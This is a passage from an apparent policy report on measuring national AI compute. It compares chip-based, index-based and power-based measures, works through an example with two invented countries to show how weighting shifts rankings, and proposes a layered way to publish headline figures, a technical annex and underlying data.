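Announced projects may never open, though, and data centres also use power for ordinary cloud services. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that the big cloud companies do not separate their AI revenue from the rest, so outsiders can't easily use revenue to estimate the AI share.

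Newer chips also perform more computation per megawatt. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 400 watts, the H200 at 700 and the B200 at 1,000. At peak dense 16-bit speed, one megawatt of A100s performs about 780 petaFLOP/s, one megawatt of H200s about 1,410, and one megawatt of B200s 2,250. These figures leave out cooling and other equipment. A country that replaced all its A100s with B200s while using the same amount of power would nearly triple its peak speed, but a total in megawatts would not show the increase.

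That is an improvement of roughly 30% a year between the two chips' launches, so megawatts go out of date more slowly than most other measures. The OECD plans to add estimates of energy use and data-centre capacity to its cloud data.

| Measure | Inputs | How they combine | Cost to produce | What ages first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD cloud count | Chips offered by seven providers | Best chip sets each zone's tier | Low, mostly automated | Tier list, with each chip generation |
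| OECD.AI Index | 28 indicators | Scaled, weighted and combined | High, with gaps to estimate | Data, more than a year old when published |
| Tony Blair Institute | 25 indicators in 2023, 22 in 2024 | Data explorer for comparing countries | High, with commissioned research | List of indicators, with seven dropped after a year |
| China's total | Speed of all types of computing | Sum | High, with data needed nationwide | Number format |
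| Data-centre power | Megawatts built or planned | Sum | Moderate | Computing per megawatt, by about 30% a year |

### How the choice of measure changes the order

Whether the United States or China ranks higher depends on the measure. The last row of the next table comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the others come from the Top500 list and the OECD pilot.

| Share of the world total | United States | China |
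|---|---:|---:|
| Top500 machines, November 2022 | 25% | 32% |
| Top500 speed, November 2022 | 44% | 11% |
| Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 | 22% | 27% |
| Cloud regions with A100s, October 2023 | 38% | 19% |
| Speed of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |

China leads on measures that count machines or places, while the United States leads on measures that account for their speed or quality. The last row depends on which supercomputers the researchers could find. They reported that China's share had reached about 40% in early 2022, but were unsure whether this reflected a real trend or poor coverage.

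All five rows count machines by location, but counting by ownership can give a different result. In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu found that a country's position varied depending on whether they looked at where the machines are, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres or the nationality of the chip suppliers. Liu and Turobov report a similar reversal across the wider AI supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in it, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, but activity on Vietnamese territory accounts for four.

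Two invented countries, Ardonia and Belmark, show why rankings change. Ardonia has 30 million people and 20,000 B200s. Its cloud providers operate ten zones, five of which have B200s, and 16,000 of the chips are at one site. Belmark has 10 million people and 40,000 H200s, split equally between its only two zones.

| Measure | Ardonia | Belmark | Leader |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Tier 1 zones | 5 | 2 | Ardonia |
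| Share of zones in Tier 1 | 50% | 100% | Belmark |
| Peak 16-bit speed, exaFLOP/s | 45.0 | 39.6 | Ardonia |
| Speed of the largest site, exaFLOP/s | 36.0 | 19.8 | Ardonia |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 160,000 | 192,000 | Belmark |
| Power used by the chips, megawatts | 20 | 28 | Belmark |
| Speed per million people, exaFLOP/s | 1.5 | 4.0 | Belmark |

Ardonia is better placed to train a large model because most of its chips are together. Belmark can probably serve more users when memory limits the speed. Belmark's higher power use would put it first in a ranking by megawatts, but it is a disadvantage if electricity is scarce.

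If the figures are combined into one index, which country ranks first depends on how the measures are weighted. Suppose the leader on each measure scores 1 and the other country gets a proportionate score. Ardonia then scores 1 for arithmetic speed and 0.83 for memory bandwidth, while Belmark scores 0.88 and 1. With equal weights, Belmark leads by 0.94 to 0.92. If arithmetic speed gets more than about 58% of the weight, Ardonia leads.

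Designers of published indices also have to choose weights. Most AI rankings implicitly give heavy weight to AI and compute, according to Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion article. Stanford University's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) uses weights chosen by experts but lets users change them. It also offers a per-capita ranking, in which small countries such as Singapore do well. Adjustable weights make the designers' judgement visible, but they also let a government advertise whichever version of the ranking suits it.

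The example can go out of date too. If the OECD eventually moves the H200 to Tier 2, Belmark's count of Tier 1 zones will fall from two to zero and its Tier 1 share from 100% to zero, while its figures for speed, memory and power stay the same.

### A layered design

Officials could keep most of the detail without expecting everyone to read it by publishing a short set of headline figures, a technical annex and the underlying data.

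| Layer | Possible contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | Total speed in H100-equivalents, total memory bandwidth, speed of the largest linked system, power used for AI | Ministers and journalists |
| Technical annex | Number formats, coverage, rules on ownership and location, dated chip tiers | Analysts |
| Underlying data | Number of chips by model, site, owner and date, with link speeds between sites | Statisticians and researchers |

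Together, the four headline figures would help with decisions about training models, serving users and planning the electricity grid. They are harder to present than a single number, but combining them would require weights, and the result would depend on the weights chosen, as with Ardonia and Belmark.

Some official publications already have part of this structure. The UK government's *Compute evidence annex* sets out projected supply, the gap between supply and demand, and the method behind the model. *Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) covers AI compute and ends with a statistical annex. The cloud count nearly has all three layers, because the OECD publishes country shares, an explanation of the method and the list of chips. Outsiders can see from that list that the TPU v3 appears twice.

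Confidentiality is the main obstacle to the bottom layer. Cloud companies treat the number of GPUs in each region as highly sensitive, and if a country has only one large operator, even the national total reveals that company's GPU count. A government can still collect the data without publishing all of it. Norway already requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Officials could release rounded or delayed figures and keep the exact ones for recalculating the series. Outsiders would then have to trust some of the calculations, so an independent audit would be worthwhile.

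The bottom layer is also the most expensive and has the fewest readers, so it is an obvious candidate for cuts when budgets are tight. Cutting it would do little visible damage at first, but several years later, when officials needed to change the unit, they would have only old totals to work from.

A government could also replace a headline measure whenever its country's ranking fell. Keeping the same measures for several years would discourage this. If a new measure became necessary, officials could publish both for a while before dropping the old one.

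A country with little money or data can start by describing its computing facilities in words, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) does for each country's scientific supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions. These descriptions don't support a ranking, but they show officials which operators to ask for numbers. A few large sites probably hold most of a country's AI chips, so officials could get a fairly good total by registering those first and leaving small offices and universities until later.
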